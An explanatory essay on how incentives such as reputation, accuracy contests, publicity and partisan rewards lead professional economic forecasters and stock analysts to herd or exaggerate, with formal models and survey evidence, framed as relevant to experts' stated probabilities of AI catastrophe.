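# Strategic bias in professional forecasters' published predictions, and what it implies for stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

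## Published forecasts and what it means for one to be biased

Professional forecasters publish predictions as part of their jobs, such as next year's economic growth, inflation or interest rates, or a company's next earnings. Investors, firms and governments use these forecasts to plan, and economists use them to measure what well-informed people expect. But a published forecast can also win the forecaster a prize or a client, or please an employer, even if the forecaster doesn't believe it. A *strategic bias* is a gap that a forecaster deliberately creates between the published number and their own best estimate in order to gain some reward.

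Experts who publicly state a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe are in a similar position. Each has a *credence*, the probability they privately hold, and a *stated probability*, the one they announce, which can attract attention or change policy. Researchers may never be able to score these statements against an outcome, but they can score economic forecasts, so the long record of those forecasts is one of the few sources of evidence on how far incentives shift a published number, and in which direction.

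### Who forecasts, and who pays

Macroeconomic forecasters predict figures for a whole economy. Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* classifies the 129 firms that gave growth forecasts to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They were 38 independent forecasting businesses, 30 banks, 18 industrial corporations, 14 securities firms, 12 firms that build statistical models of the economy, and 17 others, including insurers, industry associations and government agencies.

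Some of these employers mainly want accuracy, while others also want publicity. An economist at a manufacturer mostly advises the company's own managers, who lose money if they plan for a boom and get a slump. An economist at a large bank or securities firm mostly advises clients, and keeps the employer's name in front of them through speeches, television interviews and press quotations. Independent consultants have to market themselves. The newsletter doesn't pay contributors for their forecasts, but the exposure can be valuable. When President Clinton nominated the forecaster Laurence Meyer to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers noted that his firm had twice produced the top forecast in *Blue Chip*.

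The other profession is that of the *sell-side analyst*, who works for a brokerage or investment bank and follows a limited set of companies. Analysts publish forecasts of each company's earnings and recommend whether to buy, hold or sell its shares. Investors read this research, but the employer pays the analyst, and it earns money from trading commissions and from investment banking, such as helping companies issue shares. Analysts also want access to the managers of the companies they cover. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) lists all of these among the conflicts of interest that researchers have blamed for analysts' biased forecasts. The conflict is easiest to see for an *affiliated analyst*, whose employer has investment-banking business with the company covered.

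### The surveys and databases

Most of the research draws on five collections of forecasts, and they differ in whether readers can see who made each one.

*Business Week* printed economists' names and their forecasts for the coming year in its year-end issue, with a photograph and profile of the economist whose forecast for the previous year had been most accurate. The number of forecasts rose from about 20 in 1972 to more than 60 in 2004.

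*Blue Chip Economic Indicators* is a monthly newsletter that prints each forecast beside the name of the organisation that made it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The trusted benchmark for economic and financial decision-making*, its publisher surveys 40 to 50 economists and institutions and sells the results to corporate planners, risk managers, government agencies and others. Asterisks in the tables mark past winners of its annual accuracy award.

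The *Wall Street Journal* has published economists' forecasts since 1981, with each economist's name and employer (Mitchell and Pearce, *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, 2004). The panel grew from 12 members in January 1982 to 72 by July 2026 (Financial News, *U.S. Economists Say Recession Odds Fall Even Amid Iran War*, 2026). The *Journal* also congratulates its best performers in print, and this publicity is a kind of reward for taking part. The National Association of Realtors, the American estate agents' trade body, has reproduced on its website a *Journal* article congratulating five panelists on their forecasts for 2024, one of them the association's own economist.

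The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) is a quarterly survey that began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. The bank releases every individual forecast but always replaces the forecaster's name with a confidential number, without exception, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It thanks many participants by name elsewhere, so outsiders know roughly who is on the panel but not who made which forecast. Panelists also give probabilities. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), 33 forecasters put the chance that the American economy would shrink in the third quarter at 25.1% on average.

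For sell-side analysts, the main source is the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System (I/B/E/S), a commercial database of earnings forecasts that brokerages supply. Each entry has codes for the analyst and the brokerage, so researchers can track an analyst over time and across employers. Clients see the analyst's name on the research.

*Business Week*, *Blue Chip* and the *Journal* publish *attributed forecasts*, which appear with the name of the forecaster or firm. The SPF publishes *anonymous forecasts*. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) suggest in *Surveys of Professionals* that this anonymity may discourage strategic reporting.

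### Honest forecasts, herding and exaggeration

Suppose that public information (what every forecaster knows, such as official statistics) points to economic growth of 2% next year. One forecaster also has private evidence, perhaps from a model she built, that points to 4%. If the two are equally precise, she should weight them equally, which gives 3%. This is her *honest forecast*, her best estimate given everything she knows. In the standard models, it is the mean of her beliefs after she has seen her evidence.

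The general rule, in the model that Marinovic and colleagues use, is a weighted average:

honest forecast = (ν × public estimate + τ × own evidence) / (ν + τ)

Here ν is the precision of the public information and τ is the precision of the forecaster's own evidence. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so a noisier source gets less weight.

The *consensus* is the average, or sometimes the median, of all the forecasts in a survey at a given date. Suppose for simplicity that the other forecasters' private evidence cancels out, so that the consensus is also 2%. If our forecaster publishes 2.5%, she is *herding*, which means publishing a forecast closer to the consensus than her honest one. She has given her own evidence 25% of the weight when she should have given it 50%. If she publishes 3.2%, she is *exaggerating*, or anti-herding, because her published forecast is further from the consensus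 than her honest one. Her own evidence then gets 60% of the weight.

*Boldness* is the absolute distance of a forecast from the consensus, whatever its cause. Suppose the consensus is 2% and a forecaster's honest estimate is 3%. If she publishes 2.5%, her forecast is bold by half a percentage point even though she is herding toward the consensus. Publishing 3% would be honest and bold by a full point.

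Anyone with a copy of the survey can calculate a forecast's boldness, meaning its distance from the consensus. In the August 2023 issue of Wolters Kluwer's *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, the consensus forecast for American growth in 2024 was 0.8%. ACT Research, a past winner of the accuracy award, gave the highest forecast, 2.2%, which was 1.4 points above the consensus. The bank PNC gave the lowest, a contraction of 0.3%, which was 1.1 points below it. A reader can't tell from the table whether either firm exaggerated, herded, or published exactly what its economists thought.

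To tell whether a published forecast is biased, a researcher would need to compare it with the honest forecast, which nobody observes. The honest forecast depends on the forecaster's private evidence and how precise that evidence was, and an outsider sees neither. For the forecaster who publishes 3.2%, that number is her honest forecast if her evidence is one and a half times as precise as the public information. If her evidence is only a third as precise, her honest forecast is 2.5%, and publishing 2.5% would not be herding. A forecast's distance from the consensus therefore doesn't establish whether it is strategic or sincere.

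Asking forecasters what they believe is of limited help, because surveys ask for a single number without specifying which one, as Clements and colleagues point out. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of 3% growth and a 20% chance of a 1% contraction. The mean of her beliefs is 2.2%, but the median and the most likely outcome are both 3%, and she could sincerely report any of them. When the European Central Bank asked the panel of its own survey of professional forecasters, most members at first said they reported the mean, but in later rounds more of them named the median or the most likely value. The target is also unclear, because statistical agencies revise growth figures for years and the questionnaires do not specify whether forecasters should predict the first release or a later one. Inspecting a forecaster's model would not settle what she believes either, since most SPF panelists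 who answered a one-off survey about their methods said they adjust their model's output by judgement.

Economists tend to treat published forecasts as beliefs. For example, *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters* (Jacobs, 2026) studies which economic news leads forecasters to revise their numbers. This is a fair way to study beliefs if forecasters report honestly, but otherwise the revisions reflect some mixture of belief and incentive.

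A forecaster's average error won't reveal herding or exaggeration. Someone who herds publishes too low a number when her evidence lies above the consensus and too high a number when it lies below. Over enough years these errors cancel, so her average error is zero even though she shaded nearly every forecast. Bias shifts the average only if it always pushes in the same direction, as when an analyst wants to please the companies she covers. A forecaster can therefore be unbiased on average, which is the usual statistical sense, even if she strategically shades every forecast.

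### Three readings of a biased forecast

If researchers find a pattern in forecasters' errors that honest and competent forecasters should not produce, they have three possible explanations, each of which can account for the same published number.

One possible source of bias is strategy. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) suggests that forecasters may use their forecasts to manipulate what others believe about their ability. This is a *reputation motive*, the wish to be thought well informed by those who judge the forecaster. Forecasters may also have a *contest motive*, the wish to be the most accurate when the winner takes most of the reward, or a *publicity motive*, the wish for attention, whether from winning or from holding an unusual view. A *partisan motive* is the wish to move the audience's belief in one direction because the forecaster, an employer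 or a client gains from it. These motives do not all have the same effect, and theorists have built formal models to work out which should produce herding and which exaggeration.

Another explanation is *asymmetric loss*, in which an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other, so the best report is not the mean. Suppose our forecaster advises a company that loses three times as much, per percentage point, when growth falls short of her forecast as when growth exceeds it. The most useful forecast for this client is one that growth has a three-in-four chance of exceeding. If her beliefs form a bell curve around 3%, with a standard deviation of three quarters of a point, that forecast is 2.5%. She would have published the same number if she were herding, but here the consensus did not influence her.

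These two explanations overlap somewhat. Marinovic and colleagues present their model of strategic forecasting as a possible source of asymmetric losses, since a forecaster's pay or standing can make some errors worse for them than others. The useful distinction is between losses caused by the error itself, as with the company that built too much, and rewards the forecaster gets from publishing a particular number.

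Finally, the forecaster may be wrong. *Overconfidence* means sincerely giving one's own information more weight than its accuracy warrants. If she believes her evidence is one and a half times as precise as the public information when the two are equally precise, she will calculate 3.2% and publish that as her true estimate. If she trusts her evidence too little, she will sincerely publish something like 2.5%. Forecasters may also start from different beliefs about how the economy works or read the same statistics differently, so even a wide spread of forecasts need not involve mistakes in handling the evidence or strategic motives.

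The *Business Week* forecasts show how hard it is to distinguish strategic exaggeration from overconfidence. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts from 1972 to 2004 and estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, twice the 0.13 that was warranted. The researchers interpret this as exaggeration by people competing to be the most accurate, but acknowledge that overconfidence would also fit the evidence. They also acknowledge that their estimate may be too high if forecasters began with different beliefs, because their model assumes a shared starting point.

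In the same data, the average forecast was 2.7% growth, and actual growth averaged 3.2%. A contest for accuracy would not explain this pessimism, because forecasters in the contest model exaggerate upwards as often as downwards. The forecasters could have considered missing a recession worse than wrongly predicting one, or they could simply have made errors. Some of the gap may also come from data revisions, because Marinovic and colleagues compared the forecasts with the latest revised figures, which were not available when the forecasts were published. Laster and colleagues used the first official release, partly to avoid this problem.

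More data of the same kind would not settle whether a forecaster is strategic or overconfident, because both types can publish identical numbers year after year. Changing forecasters' rewards while the evidence stayed the same would help more, because only the strategic forecaster should then publish different numbers.

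## Why a forecaster might not report what they believe

Economists predict what a strategic forecaster will publish by specifying what she knows, who judges her and what she gains from their judgement. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004) modelled a forecaster who wants to look well informed and one who wants to win a contest, and found that the two motives shift the published forecast in opposite directions. Marinovic and colleagues later combined both motives in one model.

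Both works start from the situation in the growth example. Everyone shares the same public information, which gives the outcome a bell-shaped distribution with mean µ and precision ν. Each forecaster also receives a private *signal* s, which equals the true outcome plus a random error with precision τ. All the forecasters publish at the same time, and everyone later sees the outcome. As before, an honest forecaster gives the signal a weight of τ/(τ + ν).

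In the example, µ is 2%, s is 4% and the honest forecast is 3%. This corresponds to ν and τ both equal to 1, or a standard deviation of one percentage point for each.

Honest forecasts can look too cautious. If growth turns out to be 4%, honest forecasters in this example will have published 3% on average, because each gave the public estimate of 2% half the weight. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the popular press often interprets such misses as herd behaviour. But forecasters whose predictions are too moderate in extreme years may have reported honestly from limited information.

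### Wanting to look well informed

Suppose our forecaster's clients pay more for someone with precise information. They can't directly observe how precise hers is, and in the basic model she doesn't know either. But once growth is known, they can work out what her evidence must have been and check how close it was to the actual figure.

Suppose also that the clients believe she reports honestly. If she publishes 3%, they know that half of that number came from the public estimate of 2%, so they infer that her evidence pointed to 4%. In general, they calculate:

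inferred signal = [(τ + ν) × forecast − ν × µ] / τ

She expects growth of 3%, so she expects her evidence to look about one point too high. She would look better informed if the clients thought her evidence had pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would have averaged it with the public estimate of 2% and published 2.5%, so she publishes 2.5%. She herds toward the public estimate because she wants to pass off her best guess, which already draws on public information, as her private evidence alone.

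This works only on clients who take her at her word. If they learn that she publishes 2.5% when her evidence points to 4%, they will again infer 4%, and she has to publish 2.25% to make them infer 3%. If they allow for that too, she moves to 2.125%. Any rule that lets clients work out her evidence from her number gives her a reason to move closer to 2%, so no such rule is stable.

Forecasters can still report honestly in vaguer terms. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, the forecaster reveals only whether her evidence lies above or below the public estimate of 2%. She has no reason to lie about this, because if her evidence is above 2%, she expects growth to be above 2% too. Clients who hear "above" should expect growth of about 2.56%, the average honest forecast of everyone with evidence on that side. That is too low for our forecaster, whose honest forecast is 3%, and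 too high for a colleague whose evidence pointed to 2.2%. These gaps cancel across forecasters, so clients are not misled on average, but they lose most of the detail.

A forecaster who cares about reputation therefore tends to herd if the audience is credulous and to be vague if it is sophisticated. Real audiences probably fall somewhere in between, and a survey that asks for growth to one decimal place leaves little room to answer only "above". Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) suggest in *Reputational cheap talk* that the incentive to shade forecasts can explain what experts do when evaluators are not fully rational.

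The same paper proves that full honesty fails for almost any continuous kind of evidence. One exception is a subject with no public information. Clients then have nothing to subtract from the forecast, and the forecaster's best guess is the same as her private evidence.

For yes-or-no events, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts may still report honestly, but only if the public isn't already too sure of the answer. Suppose an expert's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. She will report it truthfully if the public probability of the event is between 20% and 80%. But if public information puts the chance of a recession at 10% and her evidence points to one, her honest probability rises only to 31%, so she still thinks she is more likely to be proved right by saying "no recession". She would say this whatever her evidence was, so her clients learn nothing from her and stay at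 10%.

### Wanting to win

In a contest the judges reward the forecaster who comes closest, and everyone else gets little or nothing. The model has a very large number of contestants, so that only those who are exactly right win, and they share the prize. The expected reward for publishing a number f is then proportional to a ratio:

(probability, given her evidence, that the outcome is f) / (share of rivals who publish f if the outcome is f)

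An honest forecast gives the forecaster her best chance of winning, because her best estimate is also the most likely outcome. But it does not maximise her expected prize, which also depends on how many people share it. Her rivals all give some weight to the public estimate of 2%, so their forecasts cluster around it, and a winner whose forecast is far from 2% shares the prize with fewer people.

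Suppose every rival is honest and the forecaster publishes 3.24% instead of 3%. Her chance of being exactly right falls by about 5%, since a bell curve is nearly flat at its peak, but the number of rivals who would share the prize with her falls by about 23%. She therefore gains by moving, and her best forecast against honest rivals is 4%.

Her rivals make the same calculation, however. When they exaggerate too, their forecasts spread out and the uncrowded ground becomes less valuable. The process settles at the point where everyone gives their own evidence the same weight, α, and nobody gains by changing it:

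α = [√(τ(τ + 4ν)) − τ] / 2ν

When ν and τ are both 1, α is 0.618, while the honest weight is 0.5. Our forecaster therefore publishes 2% plus 0.618 times 2 percentage points, which is 3.24%.

This exaggeration can persist without fooling anyone, unlike the bias in the reputation story, which depends on a credulous client. A reader who knows the rules of the contest can divide the forecaster's distance from 2% by 0.618, recover her evidence of 4%, and calculate the honest 3%, so the published number still contains all her information. Marinovic and colleagues therefore suggest that committing to judge forecasters only against each other might produce more informative forecasts than judging each one's absolute performance. That depends on readers knowing how much exaggeration to remove, which in practice they have to estimate.

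Exaggeration comes from giving the prize to whoever is closest, not from rivalry alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who care about their reputation relative to their colleagues behave just as they would if they cared only about their own reputation, provided their evidence is independent and their rewards depend smoothly on what clients believe about everyone's ability.

The exaggeration also depends on forecasters having private information. If they all have only the public information, the contest becomes a game of choosing locations, and their forecasts spread out to match the public's uncertainty about the outcome. Laster, Bennett and Geoum's model of forecasters who are paid partly for publicity is of this kind.

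### Both motives at once

Most forecasters presumably want to look competent and to win. Marinovic and colleagues model this by multiplying the two rewards together, with the reputation reward raised to the power δ and the contest reward to the power 1 − δ. The ratio θ = δ/(1 − δ) measures the strength of the reputation motive, so that θ = 0 is a pure contest. The weight on private evidence becomes:

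α(θ) = {√[τ(τ + 4ν) − 8θν²/(τ + ν)] − τ} / 2ν

In the example, this simplifies to (√(5 − 4θ) − 1)/2, which gives the following forecasts.

| Strength of reputation motive (θ) | Weight on own evidence | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure contest) | 0.618 | 3.24% |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 3.00% |
| 0.50 | 0.366 | 2.73% |
| 0.75 | 0.207 | 2.41% |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 2.00% |

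Only one value of θ produces an honest forecast. In general it is ½ × τν/(τ + ν), which is 0.25 here. Forecasters exaggerate below that value and herd above it. When θ is 1 or more, the reputation motive is so strong that no rule of this kind is stable, and forecasters give vague reports instead. The 0.25 has no everyday meaning because it depends on how the model scales the two rewards. But it shows that a forecaster can be honest because two distorting motives happen to cancel, and that a change in either one would lead her to report something other than what she believes.

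In the model, exaggeration and herding produce opposite errors. When our forecaster exaggerates by publishing 3.24%, growth averages 3%, so forecasts above the public estimate tend to be too high and forecasts below it too low. If she herds, the pattern reverses. The spread of forecasts is a worse guide to distortion. A stronger reputation motive narrows it, but honest forecasters with imprecise evidence also publish similar numbers. The weight of 0.27 on private information in the *Business Week* forecasts is an estimate from this model.

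### What forecasters know about their own ability

Other economists' models of reputation over a career sometimes make opposite predictions about who conforms. Much of the disagreement arises because some models assume people know their own ability and others don't.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information to protect their reputations. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each is either smart, with informative evidence, or dumb, with evidence that is pure noise, and no one, including the managers, knows which. The labour market later sees whether the investment paid off. Scharfstein and Stein argued that the second manager copies the first because smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. If the two disagree, at least one is probably dumb, but if they are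 wrong together, they may just have been unlucky.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that copying doesn't require shared mistakes. Suppose the public thinks an investment has a 55% chance of success. The first manager invests, which reveals that her evidence was good, but the second manager's evidence is bad. If their evidence is equally reliable, the two pieces cancel, and the second manager also puts the chance of success at 55%. She invests despite her own evidence, because she is still more likely to look right if she does. Scharfstein and Stein's original result needed shared mistakes only because they had assumed, in effect, that the public started out evenly balanced between expecting success and expecting failure.

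Stock analysts also publish one after another and can see earlier forecasts. Trueman (1994), in *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior*, showed that analysts tend to publish earnings forecasts too close to what people already expected and to what other analysts have announced. In his model, unlike Scharfstein and Stein's, analysts know their own ability, and the less able ones imitate other analysts.

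Knowing their own ability can also push forecasters the other way, toward exaggeration. Suppose two forecasters have evidence pointing to 4%, while the public information points to 2%. One knows that her evidence is three times as precise as the public information, so she honestly publishes 3.5%. The other knows that hers is only a third as precise, so she honestly publishes 2.5%. Clients who understand this will take a forecast far from 2% as a sign of ability, which tempts both forecasters to move further out. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that forecasters who know their ability want to exaggerate if clients expect an honest best estimate. According to Marinovic and colleagues, this incentive is stronger than the incentive to herd when the public information is precise. When the outcome is very uncertain to begin with, a forecaster gains little by standing out, and the incentive to herd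 is stronger.

In the recession example, experts who know their own ability still give some warnings. Suppose strong experts are right 85% of the time and weak ones 75%. A strong expert whose evidence points to a recession thinks the chance is only about 39%, but in Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium she always reports the evidence, while a weak expert does so only some of the time. Clients know this, so the unpopular report itself raises their opinion of the expert. A strong expert may therefore predict a recession that she doesn't expect to happen.

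Avery and Chevalier (1999) apply this distinction to age. In Marinovic and colleagues' summary of their argument, young managers stay close to the crowd because they know little about their own ability, while older managers have learned how good they are and exaggerate.

Zwiebel (1995) has employers compare managers with their peers and gets a different pattern, in which managers of middling ability conform most. If a manager does what everyone else does, her employer can use the others' results as a benchmark and judge her quite accurately. This suits a manager of middling ability, who is good enough to keep her job if judged accurately. A weak manager expects to fail an accurate test, so she may try something unusual to make her ability harder to judge. A very strong manager may also try something unusual if it is the better course, because she can bear the risk.

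### When nobody sees the outcome

In most of these models, evaluators eventually learn the outcome and can compare it with the forecast. This weakens the reputational incentive to stay near the public estimate, because a forecaster who does so will look bad if the outcome is far from it. Marinovic and colleagues remark that forecasters who cared only about reputation would always publish the public estimate if no one could observe the outcome.

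Suppose clients will never learn the growth rate. If our forecaster publishes 3% and they infer that her evidence pointed to 4%, they can compare that evidence only with their own earlier estimate of 2%. Combining the two, they estimate growth at 3% and conclude that her evidence was probably off by a point. Evidence of exactly 2% would give them no reason to suspect an error, so she publishes 2%. Every other forecaster does the same, and the clients learn nothing. A contest for accuracy would not counteract this, because nobody could identify the winner without knowing the growth rate.

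The result depends on forecasters not knowing how good their evidence is. Prendergast and Stole (1996) also studied an evaluator who judges managers without seeing the outcome, but their managers know how precise their own information is. The evaluator can then judge only by how strongly each manager acts on her information, so managers exaggerate. A manager who makes a series of visible decisions about an unchanging situation overreacts at first, to show that she has learned a lot. Later she underreacts, because a large change of course would suggest that her earlier information was poor. Avery and Chevalier predict the opposite pattern with age.

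Theory therefore doesn't give a single prediction for forecasts that nobody will ever score. It predicts that people who are unsure of their own ability, and want others to think well of it, will repeat the accepted view, while people who know their ability, and whose audience treats a strong opinion as a sign of knowledge, will exaggerate how much they disagree with it. In their handbook chapter, Ottaviani, Sørensen and their co-author treat both results as robust to small changes, such as a little information about the outcome or about one's own ability, so the difficult cases are those in between.

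### Wanting the audience to believe something

The distortions from herding and from exaggeration each cancel out over many forecasts, so none of the motives so far makes forecasts too high or too low on average. Marinovic and colleagues get a consistent bias in one direction only when they add a partisan motive.

They do this by changing what the audience rewards. The audience now favours a forecaster whose evidence appears to lie a certain distance, β, above the outcome, rather than one whose evidence matched it. A positive β represents a reward for optimism, such as a brokerage might offer an analyst whose optimistic forecasts bring in banking business, and a negative β would represent a reward for pessimism.

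The forecaster then gives her evidence the same weight as before, but adds a constant to every forecast. Solving the model's condition for the best forecast gives:

average bias = 2βθ / (τ + να)

Suppose β is one percentage point, and the reputation and contest motives offset each other, so that she would otherwise publish her honest forecast. The constant is then a third of a point, so she publishes 3.33% instead of 3%. If her evidence had pointed to 0%, her honest forecast would have been 1%, and she would have published 1.33%.

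The solution printed in the handbook chapter swaps the weights on the public estimate and private evidence. This appears to be a slip, because the printed solution doesn't satisfy the chapter's own condition. Marinovic and colleagues state that forecasters with more precise evidence will be more biased, but the corrected formula implies that they will be less biased if the incentives are the same. Under both formulas, the bias grows with the reward for optimism.

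A reader who knew β could subtract the constant and recover what the forecaster believed. Otherwise, the forecasts would mislead them in the same direction every time, and averaging many forecasts would not remove the bias if the forecasters all had the same partisan motive.

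## Age, experience and boldness

Models of reputation differ on how forecasters change over a career. Avery and Chevalier expect young forecasters to stay close to the consensus and experienced ones to depart from it, while Prendergast and Stole expect the reverse. Economists have looked for these patterns in surveys that follow the same forecasters for decades, and in records of which stock analysts kept their jobs.

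### Economists in *Business Week*

Lamont used experience to test whether incentives affect published forecasts at all. In his model, which Mitchell and Pearce set out, a forecaster's reward depends on two distances:

reward = R(|forecast − outcome|, |forecast − average of the other forecasts|)

In the model, a forecaster's reward falls as her forecast gets further from the outcome. Her reward may rise, fall or stay the same as her forecast gets further from the other forecasters'. If it stays the same, she should publish her honest forecast. If it rises, she should exaggerate how much she differs from them, and if it falls, she should herd.

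Lamont looked for changes in forecasters' boldness over their careers. He argued that age shouldn't matter to a forecaster who cares only about accuracy, while one who cares about her reputation might become either bolder or more cautious. Counting a change in either direction as evidence of strategy favors the strategic explanation, because honest forecasters can change too. If an honest forecaster's evidence becomes more precise with practice, she should move away from the consensus, but her accuracy should also improve.

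Lamont used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts of the next year's economic growth, unemployment and inflation from 1971 to 1992. *The Numbers Game* (1996), a University of Chicago Magazine article on an early version of the study, reports that the forecasts came from 118 economists and 15 econometric models. Lamont measured boldness as a forecast's distance from the average of the other forecasts, because including the forecaster's own number would pull the average toward it and make the forecast look less bold. He regressed boldness on how long the forecaster had been in the survey and whether they ran their own firm.

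Forecasters became bolder with experience. For each additional ten years, their growth forecasts moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus, which is noticeable when growth is often only 2% or 3%. They also became significantly less accurate, so better information is unlikely to explain their boldness. Forecasts from econometric models showed no significant change with time in the survey, as one would expect if the cause lay in people's careers.

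Most of the change, however, came from 11 people who founded consulting firms bearing their own names, the University of Chicago Magazine reported. They became much bolder, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. The loss of accuracy with age also disappeared once Lamont accounted for the self-employed. His explanation was that founders want publicity more than employees do, and that a good call helps a reputation more than a bad one hurts it.

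This makes the study better evidence about founders than about age. The sample is only eleven people. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because an economist who has grown confident in her unusual views may be more likely to leave a bank and start a firm, so her boldness may have come before the incentive.

### The same test on the *Wall Street Journal* panel

Mitchell and Pearce repeated the test with six-month forecasts of the interest rates on short-term Treasury bills and long-term Treasury bonds, and of the dollar-yen exchange rate. Nobody revises these figures, so it is clear what the economists were trying to predict.

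Their regression related the boldness of each forecast to the economist's time in the survey, the type of employer, and whether the firm bore the economist's name. It also controlled for the average boldness of the rest of the panel in the same survey, because forecasts spread out when the outlook is unclear.

| | Lamont | Mitchell and Pearce |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | *Business Week*, yearly | *Wall Street Journal*, twice a year |
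| Period | 1971–1992 | 1982–2002 (exchange rate from 1989) |
| Forecasters | 118 economists and 15 models | 93 economists with at least six forecasts (79 for the exchange rate) |
| Variables | Growth, unemployment, inflation | Two interest rates, yen per dollar |
| Effect of ten years' experience | 0.22 points further from the consensus, for growth | About 0.04 points closer for interest rates, and just under one yen closer |
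| Firms bearing the forecaster's name | Bolder | Bolder, by 0.13 to 0.22 points for interest rates and about 1.7 yen |

Economists with more experience forecast slightly closer to the average, whereas Lamont found the opposite. Ten years on the panel moved an economist's Treasury bill forecast toward the average by roughly a tenth of the panel's standard deviation, which was between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points in most surveys. Economists whose firms bore their own names were bolder, and this effect was several times larger. Those at other independent firms were only slightly bolder than average, and the difference was statistically clear only for the bond rate. This fits Lamont's account of publicity, since founders whose firms bear their names gain most from being quoted.

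It is hard to say why the studies disagree about age, because they differ in so many ways. Every forecaster can see the current market value of interest rates and exchange rates, which may leave less room for an eccentric view than there is when forecasting next year's growth. The periods and the mix of employers differ too. But other surveys also fail to support Lamont's result. Mitchell and Pearce cite work by Pons-Novell on unemployment forecasts in the Livingston survey, another long-running American panel, in which forecasters didn't become bolder with age. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, got a contrary result from an anonymous panel.

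Survivorship could create a false age effect in either direction. For example, if bold forecasters tend to leave a survey after a few bad misses, the veterans who remain will look cautious even if nobody has changed. The *Journal* didn't drop people for poor records. A. Gary Shilling was still on the panel in 2002, even though his mean squared error on the exchange rate was 3.4 times what it would have been if he had always predicted no change. Because people could still choose to leave, Mitchell and Pearce also allowed each economist a personal level of boldness, which in effect compares people with their own earlier selves. The experience effect stayed about the same, so the departure of bold economists probably doesn't explain it.

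In that version of the test, the differences between types of employer were no longer statistically significant, because economists seldom moved from one type to another. The panel therefore can't show whether starting a firm makes people bolder or whether bolder people are more likely to start firms.

Cohort effects are harder to rule out. Both studies measured experience by time in the survey rather than by age or years of work, so all 12 economists in the *Journal*'s January 1982 survey count as beginners. Each forecaster's experience also increases over time, so a profession-wide change in fashion could look like an effect of ageing. Controlling for the spread of forecasts in each survey partly corrects for this, but not for a change that affected long-standing members more than new ones.

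### Analysts who lose their jobs

Surveys of economists show how forecasters behave, but not what happens to those whose forecasts are far from the consensus. Databases of sell-side analysts offer some evidence because they record when an analyst stops publishing forecasts. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) treated an analyst's disappearance from the I/B/E/S database as losing the job, and asked how it depended on the accuracy and boldness of past forecasts. They ranked analysts on each measure instead of using the raw distance of their forecasts from actual earnings or from the consensus.

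Inexperienced analysts were more likely than veterans to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts and, controlling for accuracy, after bold ones. This could happen even if employers don't dislike boldness, because a manager with only a year or two of results to go on might see a forecast far from everyone else's as a further sign of weak analysis. Whatever the employer's motive, a young analyst who noticed the pattern would have a reason to herd.

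Inexperienced analysts did stay closer to the consensus. Hong and colleagues also found that they were less likely to publish early and revised their forecasts more often, as they would if they were waiting to see what other analysts said. This is stronger evidence than a change in boldness alone, because the analysts' behaviour matches what they were rewarded for. It still doesn't show that they were shading their forecasts. A beginner with poor information should publish something close to the consensus even if she is being honest, and she may revise often because she is still learning.

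Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, also found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience. Analysts with a better record of accuracy or a larger brokerage were also more likely to be bold, and those who followed many industries were less likely. The bold forecasts were more accurate than the herding ones, whereas Lamont's bold economists were less accurate.

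### Skill or licence

The growth example from the earlier sections shows how one rise in boldness can have opposite effects on accuracy. As before, the consensus equals the public estimate, and ν and τ are both 1 for a forecaster with ordinary evidence. If she gives her own evidence a weight α and the weight she should give it is h, then on average:

squared distance from consensus = α² × (1/τ + 1/ν)

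squared error = 1/(τ + ν) + (α − h)² × (1/τ + 1/ν)

The square roots of these averages, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Forecaster | Weight on own evidence | Typical distance from consensus | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, ordinary evidence | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Exaggerating to win a contest, ordinary evidence | 0.618 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Honest, evidence three times as precise | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
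| Herding, ordinary evidence | 0.366 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Honest, evidence a third as precise | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

An ordinary forecaster who exaggerates is as bold as an honest one with excellent evidence, but her errors are nearly 50% larger. If forecasters become bolder and more accurate with experience, the natural explanation is skill. If their accuracy falls as they become bolder, they may be exaggerating because their established reputations give them the freedom to do so, although growing overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

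Exaggeration in this example raises the typical error by only about 3%. An increase that small would be hard to detect in two decades of yearly forecasts, so finding no loss of accuracy doesn't show that forecasters are honest. It is similarly hard to tell young analysts who herd from those who know little, because both are about equally close to the consensus and differ only in their errors.

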